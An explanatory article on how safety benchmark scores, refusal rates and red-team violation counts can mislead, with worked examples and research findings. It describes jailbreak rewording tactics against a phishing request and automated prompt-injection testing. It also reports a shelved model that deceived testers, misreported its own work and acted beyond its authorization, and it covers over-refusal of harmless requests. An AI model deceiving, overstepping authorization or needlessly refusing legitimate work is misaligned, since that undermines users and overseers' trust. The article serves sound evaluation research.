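# Limits of benchmark scores, refusal rates and red-team violation counts as evidence of AI safety

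## What are the three measures, and what are they used to decide?

Developers of large AI models test them for safety before release and publish some of the results in a system card, a report on the model's training, tests and known faults. Three measures recur in these reports. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and developers use its scores to compare how safely models behave. A refusal rate is the share of requests in a stated set that a model declines. In red teaming, people or programs search for inputs or situations that lead a system to break its rules or cause harm. The violation count is the number of rule-breaking outputs or actions they find.

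The same request can be used in all of these tests. Suppose a user types, "Write a text message that looks as if it comes from my neighbour's bank and gets her to send back her password."

### The request as a benchmark item

Suppose a testing team includes the request in a benchmark of 500 requests that a model should not satisfy. The team sends each request to the model, and a judge, which can be a person or a model, labels each response safe or unsafe. If the judge labels 480 responses safe, the score is 96%.

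*Benchmark score = responses labelled safe ÷ items in the benchmark*

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compares benchmarking to an exam in class, with questions that stay the same over time and grades based on predetermined criteria. Two models can be compared if they take the same exam under the same conditions.

A response can be safe without being a refusal. For example, a model asked to write a fake message passes the item if it instead explains how to recognise one. OpenAI scores its own benchmarks this way. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mainly reports the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within the company's safety policies. OpenAI modelled the items on difficult conversations from real use and chose cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. The scores are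 therefore low by design, and the company warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

### The request as refused or answered

A refusal rate measures only how often a model declines requests. If a team sends it 200 harmful requests and it declines 184, the refusal rate is 92%.

*Refusal rate = requests declined ÷ requests in the set*

A high refusal rate is a fault when the requests are harmless. "Write a poster warning pensioners about fake bank messages" shares much of its vocabulary with the fraudulent request, but declining it is an over-refusal, meaning the refusal of a harmless or legitimate request. If a model declines 6 of 100 such requests, its over-refusal rate is 6%. Readers need to know what was in the set to interpret a refusal rate, and a model that declined everything would score 100% on both harmful and harmless requests. OpenAI therefore plots the safe handling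 of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. It reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessors on both.

Developers also measure how often a model refuses jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round its training to refuse. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks on biological, violent and cybersecurity topics. Attacker models wrote the prompts under instructions to break earlier GPT models, so those earlier models show lower refusal rates on the set. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data, so OpenAI could use them to test whether the model resisted attacks it had not been trained on.

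### The request as a red-team target

In red teaming, a tester tries to get the model to write the fake bank message and can word the request in any way. The tester first uses the original wording, and the model refuses. The tester then presents the request as a line in a play, makes it in Portuguese, and splits it into two innocent-looking halves. On the fourteenth attempt, the model writes a message that would fool the neighbour, and the tester records a violation. After 40 attempts, the violation count is still 1, and the attack success rate is 2.5%.

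*Attack success rate = violations ÷ attempts, for a stated attacker, budget and scoring rule*

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes both the count and the rate of violations, which it calls breaks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes the results of a public contest that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. Each attempt was a single user message. Participants achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of attempts, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. The share of participants who achieved at least one break was much higher, at about 26% (1,179 people).

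OpenAI uses a stricter rule for attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation. The model passes only if none of a fixed number of attempts, *n*, obtains unsafe help. The model in the invented session resisted 97.5% of single attempts but failed under this rule with *n* set to 40.

Programs can also carry out the attacks. OpenAI uses an automated red-teaming agent to test for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read during a task. The share of these attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of its earlier level. Both pairs of figures describe the same result, though a reader may well find the second more striking.

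### Choices inside the numbers

The choice of items, the number of attempts and the judge all affect these fractions a good deal. Suppose the model writes the fake message but leaves the bank's name blank. A strict judge labels the response unsafe, while a lenient one accepts it because the user still has work to do. Readers can't tell from the percentage alone which judge the team used.

Scores also depend on the version of the model, because developers keep changing models after launch. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of them. It also says that its policies, graders and datasets change, and advises against comparing scores directly with those in earlier cards. Within four weeks of publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI had updated some of that model's alignment tests and corrected its results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health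 questions, because of an error in the set-up. Settings affect scores too. The system card for the earlier GPT-5.6 plots performance against reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model applies to a problem, instead of giving a single score.

Last, the team decides whether to test the model alone or the product around it. A commercial chatbot usually has safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers, separate programs that detect harmful requests or responses. OpenAI ran its main benchmarks and its jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards, to see the model's underlying behaviour. It ran its tests for users under 18 with the protections for that group switched on. Both choices are reasonable, but the under-18 tests come closer to describing the product.

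### Who relies on the numbers

Developers are the first to use these measures, to decide whether a model may go ahead. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares companies' policies, which set conditions for halting development or deployment and schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. The decision can come well before public release. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced evaluations of alignment (whether a model acts as people intend) that could block the model's use inside the company. These evaluations produce numbers similar to the three measures. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

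Outside evaluators produce their own numbers and examine the developers' work. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a scheme in which four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems.

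Regulators need evidence that a developer has assessed and controlled serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the European Union's AI Act. The company also has a voluntary framework for the most severe risks.

Buyers want to know whether a model is fit for their business, and many will see the results second-hand. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) condenses the GPT-6 Astra card into seven points, most of them comparisons with earlier models. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's reading of the same card for companies, warns that the leading laboratories reserve their most cyber-capable configurations for vetted users, so the configurations businesses can buy off the shelf are less capable in this area. Buyers should therefore check which configuration a published score belongs to.

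### Why failing proves more than passing

Good test results are necessary but insufficient to establish a claim such as "this model never writes fraudulent bank messages for its users". If the claim is true, the model will pass every sound test of it, so one confirmed violation refutes the claim, however many tests the model has passed. Passing is insufficient because a model that writes these messages only when asked in Portuguese will still pass a test in English.

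To confirm a violation, someone has to check that the judge labelled the response correctly, that the message could deceive a person, and that the tested version is the one the claim covers. A low score on a benchmark of hard cases does not automatically refute a developer's claim either, since the developer may have claimed only to do better than before.

If a developer claims only that the rate is low, for example that fewer than one such request in a thousand succeeds, one violation counts against the claim but does not refute it. A test with no observed violations supports the claim, and how strongly depends on the number and kind of attempts. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added the caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

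The tests are best at exposing faults before a model is released, as they did with a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, describes two faults that the alignment tests exposed. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or had not done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and at times tried to reach external tools or services when doing so could be unsafe.

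The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quoted a statement from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model had improved on "model laziness" but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) likewise reported that OpenAI considered the level of deception high. These faults were serious enough for OpenAI to stop the release despite the gains elsewhere, and it did not have to predict how the model would behave everywhere it might be used.

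GPT-6 Astra, released a few weeks earlier, did better than its predecessor on most of the tests in its system card. OpenAI still added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside customers run the model with tools, which it says takes significant computing power. The company treated the good results as one of several reasons to release the model.

### Safety cases, context and durability

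Other industries set out such reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Test results serve as evidence, and the argument has to show why they support the conclusion.

The definition follows the one that Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to consider using safety cases to assess compliance with future regulation. The practice is new, and in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it will be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

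A safety case has to cover two matters that benchmark scores, refusal rates and violation counts most often miss. One is context, meaning the users, instructions, tools, connected systems and surrounding safeguards. The fake bank message is fraud when it goes to a neighbour, but it may be legitimate teaching material when a bank's security staff use it to train their colleagues. If the model can also read a contact list and send texts, it could send the message itself. CSET makes a related distinction between evaluating a model's outputs and evaluating their effects on people and other systems. For example, the first kind of evaluation would test whether a model can write the message, and the second would test whether the message makes a fraudster more likely to succeed.

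The other is durability, which means that safe behaviour persists through long interactions, over time and after changes to the model. A model may decline the request in the first message of a conversation but write the text after two hundred messages about the neighbour's finances. It may also decline throughout the tests before release but comply some months later, after a customer has fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data, and this can happen even when that data consists only of the customer's own marketing messages.

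## Does a safety benchmark score measure safety?

A model's score of 96% on the invented benchmark shows only how a judge labelled its 500 responses. People usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model will help fraudsters or whether it is safer than a model that scored 91%. How well the score supports such conclusions depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it reflects the property its users say it measures. The term comes from psychometrics, the science of measuring people's abilities and traits, where a construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or reading ability.

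In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Batalis (2026) recommends reading safety tests as scientists read experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. In Batalis's example, someone who cannot name the capital of Laos may still pick Vientiane from a list that also offers London, Paris and Rome. Both questions test geography, but they provide evidence of different abilities. Similarly, a model that can find errors planted in a published laboratory protocol may be unable to help a user whose own experiment has failed.

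Testers make several choices when they turn a safety concern into a benchmark score. CSET starts from an overall concern, such as a model helping a non-expert make a bioweapon. That concern covers a range of outcomes, each of which can be measured in different ways. A model could likewise help a fraudster by writing the message, choosing the victims or keeping up the conversation once a victim replies. A benchmark of single requests for messages tests only the first kind of help, so a good score is weak evidence about the other two.

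### What goes into one HELM Safety score

Many safety scores combine several tests. Stanford University's *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five existing datasets so that outsiders can compare models from different developers under the same conditions. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model relies on social stereotypes. SimpleSafetyTests contains blunt requests such as "How can I make a bomb?" HarmBench covers a wider range of harmful requests, AnthropicRedTeam reuses prompts from earlier red teaming, and XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming. Two language models judge the responses on every test except BBQ.

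The overall score is the unweighted average of the five results. The 58,492 questions in BBQ therefore count as much as the 100 requests in SimpleSafetyTests, and a model can raise its score by avoiding stereotypes or by refusing to explain bomb-making. Kaiyom and colleagues wrote at the time that their suite could not label any model safe, and that the best performers were still very likely to behave unsafely in some cases.

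A benchmark is saturated when nearly all models pass nearly all items, so that its scores no longer separate them. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined a release of HELM Safety with 81 models and found that three of its datasets were saturated. Mean pass rates were between 0.92 and 0.94 on AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest, compared with 0.67 on HarmBench. The *SimpleSafetyTests* page in Stanford AIMS Lab's benchmark database also marks that dataset as saturated.

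Averaging in saturated datasets can hide a difference between models. If two models differ by ten percentage points on HarmBench and hardly at all on the other four datasets, their overall scores differ by only about two points, which readers may take for a near tie.

Newer benchmarks also become saturated. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used AI benchmarks, most of them not about safety, in which 29 had high or very high saturation. The rate was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. A saturated benchmark can still catch a weak model. In 2024, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo each passed nearly all of SimpleSafetyTests but agreed to write an email persuading strangers to send the user money.

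### Does HarmBench measure one property?

Three datasets were saturated, so Stewart and colleagues turned to HarmBench. They asked whether its score could reflect a single property, which they called "harmful refusal", the tendency to decline dangerous or rule-breaking requests. The name and the hypothesis are theirs, since the judges in HELM Safety only rated how harmful each response was.

The audit used 398 HarmBench items: 199 direct requests for something harmful, 99 requests set in a longer scenario, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it a perfect score.

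They then applied item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists use to analyse exams. It takes a table of passes and failures and estimates how able each test-taker is, how hard each item is, and how sharply each item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Here the test-takers are AI models, and "ability" is whatever makes them pass. In the standard form:

*Chance of a pass = σ(a × (θ − b))*

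The model's ability is θ, the item's difficulty is b, and the item's sharpness is a. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If a is 2, a model one unit above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance, and a model one unit below has a 12% chance.

Items can vary greatly in difficulty and still measure one property, just as a maths exam can contain easy and hard questions. A single score is inadequate when models have opposite strengths, with some passing the copyright items and failing the direct requests while others do the reverse, because one θ per model cannot predict both patterns.

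To test this, Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the roughly 32,000 responses, fitted their models to the rest and tried to predict whether the hidden ones passed. They repeated this for five different splits of the data. They graded the predictions by log-loss, a penalty that grows as a prediction gives less probability to what happened. Giving every response a 67% chance of passing, the overall pass rate, would produce a log-loss of about 0.63.

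| Abilities estimated for each AI model | Log-loss on hidden responses | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One, in the standard form | 0.470 | 63% |
| One, in its strongest form | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three: direct, scenario and copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven: one for each subject area | 0.255 | 77% |

(The typical probability is a geometric mean, which follows directly from the log-loss.)

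The fair comparison is between the strongest one-ability version, which scored 0.322, and the three-ability version, which scored 0.258 (lower is better). The one-ability version allows each item a minimum chance of a pass, however weak the model, and it predicted less well than the three-ability version in all five splits. The figure of 0.470 makes the single score look worse than it is, because an even simpler version, which treats every item as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones, reached 0.330. Seven abilities predicted barely better than three, and versions with two to ten unnamed abilities all scored around 0.28. The evidence is therefore against one property, but it does not settle how many there are.

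The copyright items differ most from the rest. Stewart and colleagues suggest this is probably because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training, and much less on whether it recognises a harmful request. A hypothetical model that passes all 298 direct and scenario items but reproduces copyrighted text every time would score 75% (298 of 398 items). A second model that passes all 100 copyright items but complies with 100 of the harmful requests would get the same score, but a bank worried about fraud would much prefer the first.

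Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items and repeated the comparison in the standard form. Using one ability gave a log-loss of 0.293, and using separate abilities for direct and scenario requests gave 0.278. Using two abilities gave better predictions in every split, but the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome rose only from about 75% to 76%. The two abilities were also closely correlated (0.785 in the full analysis). Most of the evidence against a single score therefore comes from the copyright items. A single score for the other 298 items would come much closer to measuring one thing, though it would still miss some structure that Stewart and colleagues found.

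Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. If HarmBench measured only refusal of harmful requests, models with the same overall ability should be equally likely to pass any given item, whichever company developed them. On 13 items, they were not. When the researchers matched the models separately on direct, scenario and copyright items, only one such item remained. Much of the apparent difference between the developers may have come from combining different kinds of items into one score. The researchers do not rule out real differences, because they estimated the separate abilities from the same items they were testing, so matching on those abilities could hide such differences.

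The sample also limits the audit. It consists of the 81 models that happened to be on the leaderboard with complete data, the newest from November 2025. Models from the same developer share training methods, so their results are not independent. According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* documentation, the wider HELM project entered maintenance mode in June 2026. Two language models assigned the passes and failures, and Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring system. Their result applies to these 81 models and to HarmBench as HELM scores it.

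### What most safety benchmarks leave out

A combined score can mislead even if each of its parts measures one property well, because the parts may omit important risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only known risks. Their designers chose a type of harm and wrote prompts to trigger it. Another 33 search for new forms of a risk that researchers already anticipate, for example by generating new jailbreaks automatically. Only two could reveal a kind of failure nobody had foreseen. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative.

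It is sensible to test for known risks first, since a developer would look careless if its model failed on them. But a good score on known risks does not show that a model is safe in general. A model can pass every test on familiar frauds and still help with a fraud that became possible only once models could make phone calls.

Benchmark scores often leave out severity as well. In 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a pass or failure rate, which counts a clumsy message that would fool nobody the same as a complete plan for robbing a thousand pensioners. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those justify the levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The others rely on the authors' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

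Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. The definition also covers harm the user does not intend, which a test containing only openly malicious requests would miss. For example, someone might ask for the right dose of a drug and get a dangerous answer.

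Small score differences between models also need careful interpretation. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of the safety benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty in some way, but typically in a disclaimer, which does not help a reader decide whether 96% is really better than 95%.

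### Weighting failures by how often people ask

A benchmark may give equal space to requests that are very unequal in real use. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

*Expected frequency of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category*

The refusal rates come from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark with risk categories drawn from company policies and regulations. The share of real requests comes from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with a chatbot. The worked example is Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, which illustrates the method but is too old to be much evidence about current models.

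The main table in the paper contains an error. With the refusal rates and shares printed there, the formula gives about 0.0015 for violence and 0.0090 for sexual content, but the table gives 0.0115 and 0.0012. The two categories' refusal rates and results have changed places. The paper's appendix has them the right way round:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Expected harmful answers per 100,000 requests |
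|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | about 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | about 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | about 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | about 1,150 |

The expected number of harmful answers differs almost tenfold between violence and sexual content, even though the refusal rates are within about four percentage points of each other. Nearly all of the gap in harmful answers comes from how often people make each kind of request.

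Weighting can also reveal differences between models with similar overall refusal rates. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 84.7% of requests across the whole benchmark and Claude 3 Opus refused 84.4%, but on sexual content Sonnet refused 82.6% and Opus 68.8%. The formula gives about 1,030 harmful answers per 100,000 requests for Sonnet and 1,850 for Opus.

The result is a rough estimate. WildChat's users may differ from those of a particular product, and the formula makes the large assumption that a model fails on real requests as often as on test items. It also counts all failures equally, although one answer that helps someone carry out an attack could matter more than a thousand that contain unwanted sexual material.

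Yu and colleagues account for severity by extending the calculation to expected legal costs. They multiply GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on copyright requests, about 0.6% when testers added jailbreaks, by the share of such requests in real use, the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, the number of requests a year and the typical damages. For a platform with 1,000 daily users, the expected cost is around $10,000 a year. Several of these factors are guesses. The true expected cost could be considerably higher, because the damages figure is the midpoint of court awards on a logarithmic scale, which is lower than the average award. Still, the estimate shows that a failure rate below 1% can be expensive.

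A newer example involves American teenagers' conversations with chatbots about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the chosen standard of care 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues still put the potential burden of harm about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, because they estimate that it has 46,200 such interactions a month and Claude Sonnet 5 has 2,300. Per interaction, the burden is somewhat larger for Claude Sonnet 5. A regulator deciding where to look first would want the total, whereas a parent choosing a chatbot would want the figure per conversation.

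### Gains in capability that look like gains in safety

A safety score may also rise for reasons largely unrelated to safety work. In 2024, Ren and colleagues used the word "safetywashing" for presenting general capability improvements as progress on safety. They compared many models and found that scores on a good number of safety benchmarks rose with general capability. Yu and colleagues repeat the warning in their review.

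Some safety benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and a model with better reading comprehension will choose the right answer more often. Its developer could then report a higher safety score without having done anything to make the model safer. One can check for this by plotting the safety scores of many models against a measure of their general capability. If capability predicts the safety score almost perfectly, the score adds little information beyond a capability test.

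A safety gain can be real even if it correlates with capability. A more capable model may be better at recognising that a request for a "bank reminder" is a fraud, which benefits its users. But greater capability also makes the remaining failures more dangerous. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-2, a model from 2019, could not have designed a weapon even if it never refused a request, while a much stronger model might. Risk can therefore rise while the failure rate falls, and a developer who wants credit for its safety work needs to show an improvement beyond what capability alone would predict.

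### Test items in the training data

Scores can also rise because benchmark items were in a model's training data, which is called contamination. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on large parts of the internet, where many benchmarks are public. Developers can also deliberately train a model on the benchmark's items or close copies of them, which is called training to the test.

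In a knowledge test, contamination lets a model recall answers it could not have worked out. A model that has learned to refuse the 500 particular requests in a safety test does refuse them, and those refusals are worth keeping, but its score is no longer good evidence of how it will respond to other requests. Ulurmak and Kurban connect this problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

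A safety score can depend closely on the wording of the test items. Kaiyom and colleagues gave nine models the HarmBench requests in their plain form, and then with a jailbreak added, in the form of a string of characters that looks meaningless to people. Scores fell by an average of 25.9%. Claude 3 Haiku dropped from 0.913 to 0.625 and GPT-4o mini from 0.849 to 0.765, which reversed their order. The plain scores were therefore a poor guide to which of the two would better resist the jailbreak. These results do not prove contamination, since the added text was an attack.

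Testers can protect a benchmark by keeping its items private, as Gray Swan does, or by replacing them regularly. LiveBench, a capability benchmark that Ulurmak and Kurban describe, draws its questions from recent sources for this reason. However, outsiders cannot check private items, and new items make it harder to compare this year's score with last year's.

### What a combined score can still do

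Benchmark scores still have uses, even according to their critics. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite score can rank models on overall safety and that this is enough for some purposes. A buyer with forty candidate models could reasonably use the ranking to discard the bottom thirty. But the ranking is not a reliable way to choose the safest model for a particular job, because the model that ranks first overall may be weak on the behaviour that the job requires.

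Benchmarks are also good at exposing regressions, which are faults that a new version has and the old one did not. If a model falls from 96% to 91% on the same 500 requests with the same judge, it has produced 25 more unsafe responses, and the team can read them. Even a contaminated or saturated benchmark is useful for this, since a model that starts failing familiar items has clearly changed for the worse. Comparing the parts of a composite score as well as the total can reveal regressions that the average hides. In an average of five datasets, for example, a ten-point fall on HarmBench and a ten-point rise on BBQ cancel out.

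When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means only that the model scored better on a particular set of evaluations. It uses such results to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to ship with it, and what the next round of safety training should address. Choosing safeguards and planning training both require knowing which items the model failed, so a single total helps little with either.

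The judge needs checking too. In a document connected with its wellbeing research grants, Anthropic advises testers to compare the judge's labels with those of human experts, report how often they agree, and read a sample of the conversations. It also suggests using a judge model that isn't one of the models being tested. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge of another model's HarmBench responses, it failed to grade 27% of them, in many cases because it refused to assess harmful text. If a team left such responses out of the average, the score would omit some of the worst outputs.

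## What does a refusal rate leave out?

A refusal rate measures only how often a model declines, so it avoids the problem of averaging unlike tests. But developers usually calculate it on harmful requests, and most requests in real use are harmless. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, and it refuses 98% of the harmful requests and 2% of the rest. The 98% refusal rate covers the 980 harmful requests it refused but leaves out the 19,980 harmless ones.

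| Requests | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |

The developer can truthfully report that the model refuses 98% of harmful requests, but only 980 of its 20,960 refusals, or 4.7%, were of harmful requests. Training the model to refuse 99% of harmful requests would halve the number that get through, from 20 to 10, but would barely change the 4.7% figure. Cutting the over-refusal rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise that figure to about 33%.

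On these figures, the model makes about 20 needless refusals for every harmful request it stops. That may be acceptable if the harmful requests concern biological weapons and excessive if they concern clumsy fake bank messages. Judging whether the model is too cautious therefore requires knowing how severe the prevented harms are, which the refusal rate doesn't measure.

### Measuring over-refusal

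Paul Röttger and colleagues created the first dedicated test of over-refusal, *XSTest* (2023), which includes 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. Several leading models of the time refused many of them. In one set-up, Meta's Llama 2 would not explain how to blow up a balloon and called the question "not meaningful". The researchers concluded that the models were oversensitive to certain words.

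*OR-Bench* (2024) automatically generated 80,000 such prompts. It counts a refusal as an over-refusal if the model could have given a safe and plausible answer, for example when a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Across 32 models, those with higher safety scores also tended to refuse more harmless requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) gives the rank correlation as 0.89, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. A rise in a model's refusal rate may therefore mean only that the model now refuses more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

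XSTest is now close to saturated. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent prompts from several benchmarks to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the XSTest prompts, but 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts from FalseReject, a newer benchmark.

These tests also define over-refusal narrowly. *Blind Refusal* points out that they count a refusal as false only if the request itself is harmless. They leave out people who ask for help getting around an unjust or absurd rule.

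### A higher refusal rate without more protection

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models on requests about protein design, a routine part of drug research. Each of its 47 sets contained three requests with the same task but different proteins. One request concerned a harmless human protein, one a protein from a dangerous microbe, and one a "dual-use" protein, from a tightly controlled organism or a toxin. Each model received every request five times.

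To measure how well a model distinguished the requests, they used Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

*J = share of dual-use requests refused − share of harmless requests refused*

A model that refuses every dual-use request and no harmless ones scores 1. A model that refuses both equally often scores 0.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Dual-use requests refused | All requests refused | J |
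|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.671 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |

The overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, mostly because the newer version refused more harmless requests. Both versions refused every dual-use request. A reader who saw only the overall rate could mistake the increase for a gain in safety.

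J also has a weakness, because it treats every refusal of a dual-use request as correct, even though Weidener and colleagues gave these requests a legitimate research purpose. They also tried 15 openly harmful requests that any well-aligned model should refuse, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused them 96% of the time. If these requests replace the dual-use ones in the formula, the model's J rises to 0.922 and its rank rises from eighth to second. Its rank therefore depends on which research a model ought to help with, which is a question for biosecurity experts.

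A refusal may not come from the model. Jordan traced 73.7% of Claude Opus 5's refusals on the hardest part of OR-Bench to a separate classifier, so retraining the model would not remove those refusals.

### Partial answers

Many responses fall between a refusal and a full answer. In RefusalBench, 64.3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses to dual-use requests were partial, meaning they addressed the task but left out substantial parts and added caveats. Weidener and colleagues did not count these as refusals, so the refusal rate in the table is 17.0%. Counting them would raise it to 81.3%. Across all models and requests, the refusal rate was 30.2%, or 47.3% with partial, empty and off-topic responses included.

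*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) used four labels and reduced them to two, counting partial refusal as refusal and partial compliance as compliance. The refusal rate therefore depends on where the line is drawn between partial refusal and partial compliance, and careful readers may well draw it in different places.

None of these rules measures how much an answer would help someone do harm. A judge could label as "partial" both a safe explanation of how to recognise the fake bank message and the message itself with only the bank's name missing, even though the second gives a fraudster nearly everything. Full answers also differ in how much they help. Most fraudsters can write a passable text message themselves, so getting one from the model helps them little, but a working method that the user could not have found alone may help a great deal. Weidener and colleagues call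 it an open question whether strict filters in biology keep meaningful help from attackers or mainly obstruct research.

A safe alternative answer raises OpenAI's safe completion rate but can lower a refusal rate. Refusals are also harder to interpret for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, because its safeguards pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. According to Anthropic, the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests and trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one outside tester, Artificial Analysis, included the substitute answers in its scores. Another, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included them and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, which is compatible with Anthropic's 5% figure because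 few sessions involve those subjects.

### Pooling repeated answers

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can meet a refusal once and an answer the next time. Halloran (2025), in *MCP Safety Training*, gave 115 disguised malicious requests to eight versions of small open models, collected ten responses to each, and compared three ways of pooling them:

- The strict refusal rate is the share of requests that the model refused all ten times.
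- The majority refusal rate is the share that it refused more than half the time.
- The mean refusal rate is the average share of refusals per request.

For the unmodified models, the majority rate was on average 3.0 times the strict rate, and the mean rate was 4.1 times. When Halloran added safeguards, the majority rate was 2.5 to 3.8 times the strict rate. The ratio was highest for models given examples of acceptable and malicious requests alongside each query.

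The reason is simple probability. Suppose a model has a fixed chance of refusing a request, independently each time:

| Chance of refusing each time | Strict rate | Mean rate | Majority rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 80% | 97% |
| 30% | under 0.001% | 30% | 5% |

The strict rate in the first row is 0.8 to the tenth power, so it would fall further with more attempts. It is the most relevant rate when an attacker can keep trying, while the mean rate applies to someone who asks once. The majority rate fits neither case, and it makes a fairly reliable model look almost perfect.

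### Refusals to people defending networks

Researchers usually invent the harmless requests in over-refusal tests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) instead used 2,390 requests from a college competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, so every refusal was an over-refusal. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

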